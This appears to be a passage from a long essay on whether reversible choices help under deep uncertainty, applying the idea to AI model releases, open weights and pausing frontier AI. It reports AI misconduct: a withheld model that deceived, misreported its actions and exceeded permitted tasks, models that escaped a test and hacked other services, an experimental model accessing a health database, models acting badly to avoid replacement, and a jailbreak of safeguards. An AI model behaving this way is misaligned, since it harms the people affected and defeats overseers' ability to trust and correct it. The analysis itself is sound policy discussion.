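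Its results are mostly intuitive. Creating knowledge is one of the least reversible actions, because ideas spread easily. Letting a species die out is also highly irreversible, especially if nobody has kept its genetic material. Stockpiles and archives are easy to reverse, and so are laws that ban cages for hens, because a legislature can repeal them.

The verdict on hens holds only if the statute is all that counts as the law. If the barns that farmers rebuilt to comply also count, reversal is expensive, so the score depends on what the scorer chooses to include. The essayist's claim that eradicating a disease is highly reversible is stranger. The evidence is that the United States declared measles eliminated in 2000 and has had outbreaks since. But measles was still circulating in other countries, so it had never been eradicated, and nobody decided to bring it back. An achievement that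 can be undone by accident is fragile, but that doesn't make it easy to reverse on purpose.

### Effects that no one can trace

How easily an act's direct effects can be undone is no guide to how reversible its effects on who will exist are. Righting a tipped glass takes two seconds and sweeping up a broken one takes five minutes, but, as with the bus, either delay leaves a residual effect of 100 per cent on who exists. For these effects, the essayist is wrong to suspect that an act whose direct effects are easy to undo is also more reversible in general.

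The suspicion is more reasonable about effects that depend on an act's continuing. If donors stop paying for nets, the number of extra survivors stops growing, and in time the effect on population may stop growing too. The essayist makes this point, and it is a reason to prefer a yearly programme to a permanent one. But it concerns an effect that somebody has already connected with the nets. If the nets led to a war in four hundred years that would not otherwise have happened, it would not be obvious that they had caused it, and by then there would be no programme left to stop.

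The essay gives a real example of this gap. In 2023 Oliver Habryka closed the Lightcone offices, part of the infrastructure he had been building for the effective altruism and rationalist movements. One reason he gave was a growing suspicion that the movements were doing net harm, especially because their ideas had contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and may have brought an AI catastrophe closer. By the essayist's measure an office is highly reversible, but closing it could not take back the ideas that had already reached the founders of those companies.

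A programme that the donor can stop gives her the chance to correct mistakes that show up early. Suppose this chance is worth 5 units to her. The difference in value between paying for the nets and keeping the money could then be anywhere from −895 to 1,005, instead of from −900 to 1,000, and she is no better able to choose. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening. The extra 5 would settle the choice between two programmes that were identical in every other respect, because the reversible one would be better whatever their long-run effects. But a programme that can end next year will attract different staff and lead families to make different plans, and these differences have unknown effects. In the thread, DiGiovanni accepted that he wouldn't be clueless in an imaginary case of someone trapped in a box, but said he couldn't think of a real case like it.

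### The price of an exit that nobody takes

The essayist's score subtracts the cost of reversing an act, however likely anyone is to want it reversed. Suppose a town could build a hospital or a casino, and either would cost $10 million to remove. There is a 2 per cent chance that the town will want to remove the hospital and a 50 per cent chance that it will want to remove the casino. The score subtracts the same amount for both, although the expected cost of removal is $200,000 for the hospital and $5 million for the casino.

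The fault is worse when an act cannot be reversed. A doctor who publishes a cheap cure for cholera cannot take it back, so *R* is infinite, and for any *λ* above zero the score is minus infinity. A chemist who publishes a recipe for nerve gas gets the same score. If the score is used only to compare good acts, the chemist's act is excluded, but the cure still ranks below every minor kindness that someone could undo.

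A better penalty would be

*p* × min(*R*, *H*)

where *p* is the probability that the act turns out badly and *H* is the harm of leaving it in place. The smaller of the two costs is the right one, because people who would lose more by reversing an act than by living with it will live with it. If the cure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing 1,000 units of harm, its penalty is 1. If the recipe has an even chance of doing 10,000, its penalty is 5,000. These are sensible results, but to get them we need to know how likely each act is to turn out badly and how badly, which is the very knowledge that the unawareness argument denies us. Leaving *p* out doesn't avoid the problem, since it amounts to treating the hospital and the casino as equally likely to be mistakes.

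The first term of the score has a similar weakness. The essayist suggests calculating it by "bracketing", or setting aside the consequences we are clueless about and comparing acts by the rest. DiGiovanni objects that there are many ways to divide up the consequences. The donor could count the children saved and bracket everything else, which favours the nets. She could equally count a possible world with an enormous number of happy people, which the nets make slightly less likely, and bracket everything else, including the children. That division counts against the nets.

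### Whether later people will undo the right acts

The case for reversibility does not have to go through the essayist's score. Its core is that some of our acts will turn out badly, and that someone should then be able to undo them. To see what this requires, ignore the cost of reversal and suppose that an act is equally likely to be worth *V* or −*V* in total. (DiGiovanni would not grant even this much precision.) If nobody can reverse it, its expected value is zero. If later people can, let *b* be the probability that they reverse it when it is bad and *g* the probability that they reverse it when it is good. Its expected value is then

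½*V*(1 − *g*) − ½*V*(1 − *b*) = ½*V*(*b* − *g*)

Reversibility is an advantage only if *b* is greater than *g*. If later people undo 60 per cent of the bad acts and 20 per cent of the good ones, reversibility is worth a fifth of *V*. If they undo half of each, it is worth nothing, and if they undo a larger share of the good ones than of the bad, it does harm.

For the closed street, it is easy to believe that *b* is greater, since shopkeepers complain when trade falls and councils hear them. For *b* to be greater when we count an act's total effects over thousands of years, later people would have to know which acts had been good on balance. They will know more than we do, but they may be just as unable to add up all the effects.

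DiGiovanni presses a broader version of this doubt against saving money, doing research and other ways of keeping options open. In 2026 he allowed that anyone who could justify such cautious steps without arbitrary guesses should take them, but in his 2025 posts he argues that nobody has. A justification would have to show both that futures with more options are better and that the particular step leaves more options once we count its unknown side effects. Someone who saves money for a better opportunity may inspire others to do the same, and together they may miss an urgent project that would have done a great deal of good. And a person who can't say whether it is good that our descendants will exist is badly placed to say that giving them more choices is good.

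A commenter in the thread found this hard to accept. The commenter argued that learning helps with almost any goal, so it would be strange if it didn't help with impartial altruism, and if even the steps that might cure our cluelessness were no better justified than random ones. The commenter conceded that learning takes time away from other things and that new evidence can sometimes widen a range of probabilities instead of narrowing it. Another participant asked DiGiovanni whether he had ever done anything that he should have preferred, on impartial grounds, to an alternative, and suggested thinking harder about how plans backfire, or breathing, as possible examples. "I think no," he replied. He finds that answer natural because an act's side effects far outweigh its intended ones on a cosmic scale. Others will take it as a sign that one of the premises is false.

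*The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* raises a different objection, which does not depend on such scepticism. It responds to the claim that we should prevent human extinction partly because our descendants could decide to end civilisation later, whereas nobody could restart it. The post argues that people in the worst futures would be very unlikely to have the ability or the will to end civilisation, since if they could reflect carefully and act together, their world would probably not be so bad. It quotes Lukas Gloor's complaint that the argument ensures good decisions "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed".

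Some invented figures show how much difference this makes:

| | Careful future | Careless future |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it comes about | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that our act does harm there | 10% | 60% |
| Chance that people there undo a harmful act | 90% | 5% |

Averaged over the two futures, the chance that people would undo a harmful act is 47.5 per cent. But most of the harm happens in the careless future, where people are less likely to undo it. The overall chance of harm is 35 per cent, and the chance of harm that someone then undoes is 6 per cent, so later people correct only about one harmful outcome in six.

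Gloor accepts that option value has some worth, since even careful people will have some dangers left to reduce and may discover considerations that change which dangers matter most. One reader of the post fairly protested that its title encourages people to reject option value in general, when its target is an argument about extinction. A badly placed bypass doesn't make the town's next council any worse at judging bypasses, so the council may well correct the mistake. Gloor's objection is strongest against acts that harm the people who would have to reverse them. A government that closes a newspaper it dislikes could easily let it reopen, but it has also silenced the people most likely to demand that.

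Another commenter on the post observed that keeping options open works best when the options are one's own, since humanity as a whole may choose differently from the person who kept its options open. The comment imagines machines that plan to turn the universe into paperclips but first reflect at length on whether the clips should be green or blue, which would not reassure anyone else.

### Leaving the decision to others

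The essayist has an answer that doesn't depend on later people choosing well. The economist Amartya Sen judged how well people's lives go by what they are able to do and be. By that standard, an act that later people can keep or undo gives them more control over their lives, which may be good in itself. The essayist admits that the control may not reach everyone equally. For an impartial altruist, it is also only one effect among all the others, so it is another mild sweetener, too small to settle the choice when the donor's range runs from −900 to 1,000.

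The preference for reversible actions is easier to defend as a claim about what we owe to later people. A woman may leave her house to her son without conditions because she thinks its use is his decision, even if she doesn't believe he will make the best use of it. Similarly, a donor could refuse to permanently settle a question that concerns people who have had no say in it, just as she refuses to lie, without calculating the total consequences of either refusal. Being unaware of some long-run effects doesn't undermine such reasons, but acting on them is not the same as doing the most good.

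People can compare how reversible two acts are without knowing which is better. A donor who supplies bed nets can stop by writing to the manufacturer. If she instead pays to wipe out one of the mosquito species that carry malaria, nobody may be able to bring it back. She can know this while having no idea which programme would do more good over the next ten thousand years. She does need to judge whether the mosquito is among the things that should be restorable, but that is much easier than forming a view about everything that matters. The comparison doesn't give her an impartial reason to choose the nets unless she also has grounds for thinking that later decision-makers are more likely to end the net programme if it is doing harm than if it is doing good.

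## Releasing an AI model and withdrawing it

Like the donor, a company that has trained a powerful AI model may not know whether releasing it will do more good than harm, but it can work out beforehand how much of the release it could undo. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Anyone who has the file can run the model, while everyone else has to send requests to a computer that has it. Companies release models in four main ways, which differ mostly in who gets the file.

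| Form of release | What the developer can take back | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The staff's access | Code and research the model helped to produce, and anything it did to outside systems |
| Limited testers | The testers' access | What the testers learned, and any answers they saved |
| Access through the company's servers | Everyone's access | Saved answers, other models trained on them, users' habits, rivals' responses |
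| Open weights | The official download page | Every copy of the file, and every altered version |

A model that only a company's staff use can still affect outsiders, though most people would not call internal use a release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) mentions an experimental OpenAI model that accessed an Australian health system's database. Deleting that model would not undo the access. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, takes precautions even with internal use. It required GPT-6 Astra, its leading model of September 2026, to pass an evaluation of whether it behaves as intended before staff could use it. The company also encrypted saved copies of the model and monitored its reasoning while it worked.

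One model can belong to several rows of the table at once. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days". OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity features for a small group of trusted testers.

Releasing a model to a small group first limits how many people save its answers or form habits around it before a fault is found. The chance of finding a fault depends on how long this stage lasts. If a serious fault appears on average once in every 10,000 days of individual use, a trial with 500 testers has about a 14 per cent chance of revealing it in three days and about a 78 per cent chance in thirty days.

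A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off everyone's access in an afternoon, but it can't retrieve the answers it has already sent. Other developers can train their own models on those answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI treats this as a real loss. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the safety document for a later model, in which OpenAI reports that it strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation. Withdrawing a model stops rivals from collecting more answers, so it helps most when done early. Rivals will still know that such a model is possible, and that may be enough to persuade them to pay for one of their own.

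### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of trusted partners received it, for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects to "recalling" a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company complied, and because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it suspended both versions for everyone.

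Anthropic was able to withdraw the model, but it did so because the government ordered it to. Its method was too imprecise to cut off only the foreigners the order covered, so American customers lost access too.

It is less clear how much danger the withdrawal removed. The government had learned of a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model the company tried could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, attackers lost almost nothing when Fable went offline. However, Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

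The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The suspension had lasted about 18 days. Mythos came back only for a set of approved American organisations, while Anthropic kept negotiating for its other partners.

Fable came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic had trained to screen requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and passed them to an older model. Anthropic said it would keep refining the classifier to reduce these false alarms. A benchmarking group called BridgeMind reran its tests and reported that Fable's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*.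 Nobody has independently verified those scores. By 1 July the suspension had almost no remaining effect on customers' access, but if the scores are roughly right, it had a large effect on how well Fable fixed their code.

Other effects may outlast the classifier. In InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia advises companies to allow for regulatory cut-offs when they choose an AI supplier, and notes that buying the same model through several cloud providers does not protect them from an order aimed at its developer. If customers take his advice, some will keep a second supplier for years because of an interruption that lasted less than three weeks. Other lasting effects are perhaps welcome. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft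 and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of such bypasses.

### GPT-4o and its users

Fable's first users had only three days to get used to it, whereas users of OpenAI's GPT-4o had had almost fifteen months when the company launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older model from ChatGPT. Many complained immediately. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others had become attached to its manner and described the change as losing a friend. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on had been a mistake.

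OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o was technically about as reversible as a decision can be, because the model file had never left the company's control and OpenAI only had to offer the model again. But people who used ChatGPT for free did not get GPT-4o back, so the reversal was only partial.

As with the dammed valley, the longer a company waits to withdraw a model, the more people the withdrawal hurts. OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Notice gives people time to move their work elsewhere, but it probably does less for someone who regards the model as a companion.

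### Open weights and fading effects

In July 2025, for the second time that summer, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model in years. Sam Altman announced the delay in a post on 12 July, which PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reproduces. He wanted more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*).

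OpenAI published the models, called gpt-oss, that August. In the safety document, it acknowledged that determined attackers could retrain them to remove their refusals or to cause harm, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. The company therefore had to look for the worst uses before publication. Eric Wallace and other OpenAI researchers retrained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. The retrained model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk in both fields. In biology, it was at most slightly more capable than open models that anyone could already download.

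This reasoning contains two claims that people often confuse. The first is that nobody can recall the file, which is true of every open-weight release, whatever the model can do. The second is that publishing the file adds little to what people could do anyway. That depends on which other models exist, so it can become true later even if it was false on the day of publication.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. So if a company published the weights of today's best closed model, everyone would get its abilities about four months earlier than they could otherwise have expected. After that, the release would no longer affect what people can do with a downloaded model, because they could have expected another open model with the same abilities by then. This would be true even though nobody had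 reversed the release and the file was still on thousands of computers.

For a model that writes slightly better poems, this is a good reason not to worry much about recall. It is a weaker reason for a model with dangerous abilities, because harm done during the four months remains after the model's advantage is gone. If a release adds half a percentage point a month to the chance that somebody starts a deadly epidemic, it adds about two points before comparable models appear. It adds no further risk after that, but an epidemic may already have begun.

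A delay also gives defenders time. Suppose hospitals repair 15 per cent of their remaining vulnerable computers each month. After four months, about 52 per cent would still be vulnerable, so an attacker who gets the model today has nearly twice as many targets as one who gets it in four months. Anthropic's decision to give Mythos 5 to defenders first makes sense only if such a lead helps them, and publishing the weights would end it.

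The four-month figure is for general ability, and the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be much longer. OpenAI removed some material on chemical and biological weapons from the training data for gpt-oss. If most developers of open models do the same, a published model that did have the skill might go unmatched for years. The lag could also be shorter for hacking, because it is close to the ordinary programming that every developer wants its models to do well.

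The baseline also depends on what other developers decide. If ten companies each reason that a rival will soon publish something comparable, all ten may publish and so make their own forecast come true. Arms traders make a similar excuse when they say a competitor would sell the weapons anyway. The excuse is better if the competitor's model is finished and has a release date than if it is only expected. Even then, publishing a model can speed up the development of later ones, since other developers can build on it or train their own models on its answers.

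A developer that loses control of the file also loses the ability to repair it. When Anthropic learned of the Fable bypass, it could put its new classifier between every user and the model. Someone who has downloaded gpt-oss can delete any filter that came with it, and OpenAI can't make that person install a safer version. Better open models may later attract most users, but an attacker may prefer an old one with no safeguards.

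Developers' loss of control over open-weight models also protects the people who depend on those models, because the developer can't withdraw them. No order to OpenAI could have taken gpt-oss away from a researcher who had it on her own computer, and nobody who ran an open model at home could have lost it the way GPT-4o's users did.

### Holding a model back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not, so nothing left the company. Rai reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, did not always accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had improved in one respect, being less inclined to give up when a task became hard.

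Users therefore lost something, at least for a while. On 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as the company's new model for complex professional work. Some of the work people would have given GPT-6.1 in October went to older models or competitors, and some presumably went undone. Users can't get those weeks back, but the loss seems small compared with the risk of giving millions of people an agent that misreports its own actions.

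Withholding was easy to reverse here because the company could train another model quickly and still had customers waiting for it. Reversing the decision would be harder for a small developer whose only product was the withheld model. Its customers might sign long contracts elsewhere, and within a few months competitors might have something better. The developer could still release its model, but hardly anyone would want it. Withholding a model also keeps outside researchers from using it and examining its faults.

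A developer that withholds or retires a model can reverse that decision as long as it keeps the model's file. If it deletes the file, it could train again on the same data, at great expense, but it would probably get a similar model, not the same one. A user who wanted GPT-4o's manner, or a scientist trying to repeat an experiment on a particular model, might not accept the substitute.

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It wanted to avoid an irreversible loss and to be able to offer past models again. It also cited the interests of people who value a particular model and researchers who study old ones, and the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences or experiences. Another reason was safety, because its models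 had behaved badly to avoid replacement in some fictional test scenarios.

Anthropic's commitment to store its retired models doesn't keep them in use. The company explained that it retires models because the cost of offering them to the public grows roughly in proportion to their number. A former user has no more access to a stored model than to a deleted one unless the company offers it again, and the commitment ends if the company shuts down.

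Keeping the weights also carries a risk of theft, which deletion removes. Thieves could copy and publish a model that the company had withheld as too dangerous, resulting in an open-weight release the company never chose. The nuclear agencies face the same choice between keeping waste within reach and sealing it away, except that waste can't be copied. A developer can reduce the risk without deleting the weights by moving them to encrypted disks with no network connection and dividing the key among several people, though this also makes the model slower to bring back.

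## Pausing frontier AI development

A company that withholds a finished model can release it later, but a company that pauses training keeps only the ability to make the model. Supporters of a pause argue that waiting does little harm to this ability, whereas people may be unable to switch off a powerful enough AI once they build it. If so, pausing is the reversible choice. But while one project is paused, chips improve, rivals keep working, and people die of diseases that a later AI might have cured.

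### What stops and what keeps moving

In 2026 reporters used the word "pause" for a two-week halt in part of one company's training. Others use it for a worldwide ban that might last for decades. The leading companies could also agree to slow down together.

| Kind of pause | What stops | What keeps moving | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company halts some training | The training runs it chooses | Its other research and its products, all its rivals, chips, algorithms | The company |
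| Leading companies agree to slow down | Their largest training runs, or whatever else they agree on | Companies outside the agreement, chips, most work on algorithms | Any member, by leaving |
| Governments ban advanced training until conditions are met | Large training runs, and research that would make smaller ones as good | Use of existing models, specialised AI, chip production under supervision, any secret projects | The governments in charge |

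Under all three, public opinion can turn for or against AI, and about 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026) uses that figure in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to argue that the world without advanced AI is not a safe baseline.

A company can pause without anyone else's agreement. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, describes two ways to do this in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. A company with a lead can "burn" it by using the time for safety work without falling behind. Or it can drop out of the race and let others pass, perhaps because it refuses to take the risk itself. A company that burns its lead can pause only for as long as the lead lasts, and Bostrom estimates that current leads are a few months.

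An agreed slowdown gives its participants more time if the companies outside it are further behind. Suppose three companies are within four months of one another and a fourth is a year behind them. If the leader stops alone, a rival could catch up within four months, but if all three stop, the fourth needs a year to catch up.

The same calculation applies to countries. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

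They therefore propose a worldwide ban, led by the United States and China, and have drafted the treaty. It aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task, until someone can build it safely. The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Anyone could train with fewer than 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and monitoring, and above 10²⁴ the treaty would forbid training. By their estimate, training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b took about five times the upper limit, so the treaty would forbid training another model like it, though people could keep using the existing one.

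The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms need fewer operations to reach the same ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fit under the limit in a little over four years. Inspectors would monitor every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

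The ban would end when conditions allowed. The suggested conditions include several years of success in alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and a consensus that its methods would work on a superintelligence.

### Why a pause might keep options open

Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive most of the dangers of AI, including wars and mass unemployment. They treat an AI capable of permanently taking power from people differently, because nobody would be able to correct the mistake of building it. A country can resume training after a needless pause, but it may be unable to make any further decisions after building such an AI.

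The asymmetry persuades only people who believe that such a disaster is reasonably likely. It also doesn't establish when to pause, since a government could accept the asymmetry and still plan to pause in five years. The case for pausing now rests on a second claim, that the ability to pause may disappear.

Carlsmith calls creating the ability to pause "building the brakes". A government that has found out where the chips are, trained inspectors and negotiated terms with other countries can still decide not to pause, but one that has done none of this might be unable to pause if it decided to. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar order, starting with measures to share information and build trust, because no government currently wants the full treaty. Of supporters' proposals, these preparations have the best claim to preserve options, since they leave a government able to pause or continue.

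Dickens (2026) argues in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* that pausing will get harder as AI advances. AI that can do most jobs as well as skilled people will be very profitable, so companies will lobby more strongly against a pause. It will also speed up AI research. If one person in a garage can do work that used to need a team of specialists, inspectors will be unlikely to find it. Such AI may also change the economy so much that plans made today no longer fit.

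Scher and colleagues add that restricting training is enough for a pause if nobody has yet trained a dangerous model. Once a dangerous model exists, governments must also restrict how people run it, which takes far more intrusive inspection. As with open weights, governments may not be able to find every copy.

Dickens gives an important argument against his own view. The public already dislikes AI, and if AI starts taking people's jobs, anger could create the political will for a pause that is missing now. He hopes it does but doesn't want to depend on it. That seems right to me, partly because a government might get the votes for a pause in the same year that it loses the ability to enforce one.

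### Deaths during the wait

Bostrom compares superintelligence to a dangerous heart operation on a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. A superintelligence that went well would keep death rates at the level of healthy 20-year-olds, which would give them about 1,400 years. If it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy as long as

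(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below 97 per cent, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Like the analysis that Arrow and Fisher criticised, this compares acting now with never acting. Bostrom then adds the choice of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Let *p* be the risk today and *r* the rate at which it falls, and let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, which are 1/40 and 1/1,400. The delay that gives people the most years of life is

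*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a fifth each year, which makes *r* about 0.22. The best delay is then 3.2 years, and the risk on the day of launch is still almost 10 per cent. If the risk falls by only 2 per cent a year, waiting is not worth it at all. If it falls by 90 per cent a year, about 1.3 years is enough.

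In Bostrom's model, long delays are best only when the starting risk is high and safety work is fairly slow but not hopeless. He tests many variations, such as a dislike of gambling with one's life, and most change the best delay without making it very long.

One reply is that Bostrom's model counts only people who are alive now. He acknowledges this and leaves the view that counts possible future people for later work. He also notes his earlier result that very long delays can be best if we count everyone who might ever live and the delay makes extinction less likely. On that view, a slightly better chance of a long future is worth a delay of a few years, as emre kaplan argued against Barnett.

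Deaths from delayed cures still count against calling a pause reversible, because lifting the pause would not help the dead, just as reopening the street did not help the woman in the ambulance. How many such deaths a pause causes depends on whether the delayed AI would have been safe, found the cures, and got them to patients in time.

### Faster jumps and less careful places

Opponents of a pause also argue that progress would build up during it and then arrive all at once. Suppose governments ban large training runs for five years but leave chips and algorithms alone. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it will quadruple in that time. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, each operation will also achieve 243 times as much. The first company to train a model after the ban could then get the effect of nearly 1,000 times as much computing for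 the same money. AI ability would jump sharply, and no one would have learned anything from the intermediate models that would otherwise have been built.

A pause could also stop research on algorithms, as the draft treaty would. That would leave the factor of four from chips, which governments could release slowly by raising the limit a little each year. The figure of 243 is probably too high, because researchers improve algorithms partly by training large models. But a ban on research is much harder to check than a ban on big data centres. Scher and colleagues believe a research ban is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. It is also fair to doubt that governments would keep to a gradual schedule while their own companies pressed them to go faster.

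A ban that covers only some countries may send the work elsewhere. The researchers who care least about safety would be the first to move abroad or rent computers there, and governments outside the ban would see a chance to overtake. Bostrom adds that an exemption for national security would move the work into the military, where outsiders could see less of it.

Scher and colleagues answer with enforcement, starting with export controls and sanctions and going as far as disrupting a forbidden project. Carlsmith gives a different reply, which is that some countries may not want to race. In his example, if you race and your rival holds back, the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent. If your rival gets there first, it is 60 per cent, and if neither races, it is 10 per cent. Let a surviving world that you lead be worth 1, one that your rival leads 0.4, and one that you share 0.7. (These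 three values are mine.)

If your rival is holding back, racing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so holding back is better. If your rival is racing, letting it win is worth only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so racing is probably better. Mutual restraint and mutual racing can both last, because neither side gains by changing course alone. A pause could hold without outside enforcement as long as each side believed the other was keeping to it.

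Such a pause would also be easy to end by mistake, since a false report of a secret laboratory might be enough. As Carlsmith concedes, a government that doesn't believe in the danger will race regardless of what other governments do.

### Now or later

Safety researchers may need advanced models to learn how to make them safe. Opponents of a pause point out that alignment research was mostly theory before large language models arrived, and little of that theory turned out to be useful. A long ban might return the field to that condition. Supporters can reply that researchers have plenty to do on existing models, which still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks. But if the worst problems appear only in more capable systems, studying weaker ones for ten years may not reveal them.

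Bostrom favours a short pause late in development, an approach he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety work to go fastest just after someone has built an AI that could become a superintelligence, because researchers could then test the real system and get its help. He thinks the easy discoveries would run out after some months. In most of his models, the best pause at that stage lasts between a few months and a few years.

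Bostrom and Dickens disagree about timing, but their reasons can both be true. People may learn more from a late pause, and an early one may be easier to bring about. Suppose a year's pause at human level would cut the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and a year's pause now would cut it by 2. If we could have only one, we should aim for the late pause unless it was less than a fifth as likely to happen as the early one.

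An early pause would also affect the chance of a later one. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people will decide it was pointless and be less willing to stop when it matters. If this cut the chance of the late pause from 50 to 25 per cent, the early pause would gain 2 points but lose 2.5. If the early pause instead left behind a treaty and trained inspectors that raised the chance to 75 per cent, it would gain 4.5 points in all. Neither Bostrom nor Dickens has evidence on which effect is larger.

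The danger of stopping too early also shrinks as AI improves. Someone who had paused at the level of the best 2023 models would now have trouble explaining what disaster the pause had avoided. The explanation would be easier after the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into other companies' computers. Dickens notes that by the time governments agree on terms, a pause "as soon as possible" may be a pause at human level anyway.

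Merely asking for a pause carries a similar risk. If governments ignore the request and no catastrophe follows, Bostrom expects people to take later warnings less seriously. That would be unfair to those who gave the warning, since even an accurate warning of a 10 per cent risk will usually be followed by no disaster, but it could still happen.

### Pauses that never end

A pause that people intended to be short could also become permanent. Bostrom gives the example of a swimmer who means to go in but shrinks from the cold water. When the day to launch an advanced AI arrives, the people in charge may think "not today", and again on each new date. This could happen even if nobody's resolve weakened, because people in power are rarely very old or very ill and so have time to wait for safer technology. In thirty years, their successors will be in the same position.

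Competition normally keeps a pause from outlasting its purpose, because somebody else will launch if you don't. An effective worldwide ban removes that competition. Stronger enforcement means less work moves to careless places, but it also reduces the pressure to lift the ban when it has done its job. I don't see how a treaty could avoid this trade-off altogether, though it could set a date on which the ban lapses unless governments renew it.

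Under the draft, the restrictions last until conditions improve. The American and Chinese governments would make the decisions at first, and Scher and colleagues want to keep the number of governments small so that the rules can change quickly. If lifting the ban needed the consent of both, either could prolong it for reasons unrelated to safety. People could also disagree about whether the conditions had been met. An alignment researcher with ten years of good results might say that the field had shown it could make AI safe, and a critic could reply that nobody had tested the methods on a superintelligence, which the ban forbids anyone to build.

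People would also come to depend on the ban. After twenty years, many workers would have chosen careers assuming that no machine would replace them. Like the town beside the reservoir, they would have some claim against a sudden reversal.

Enforcing a ban could also create lock-in. It means tracking chips and questioning researchers, and Bostrom fears that such a system could push the world towards totalitarian government. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse it but think the present course is more dangerous, since a successful superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology. Defenders of inspection can also point out that governments have controlled nuclear material for decades without creating a world tyranny. Carlsmith supports serious efforts at restraint, but concentration of power is one of his main worries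 about international restraint.

The draft deliberately leaves the chips in existence, partly so that people can keep using today's AI. This makes the ban easier to lift but also easier to break, because a government that left the treaty would already have the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries dismantled the chips and the factories, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Honest governments that wanted to resume would face the same delay, so making the pause harder to cheat on in this way would also make it harder to undo.

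### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. On 18 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It said it used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work continued. The company's largest planned run remained on hold.

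OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

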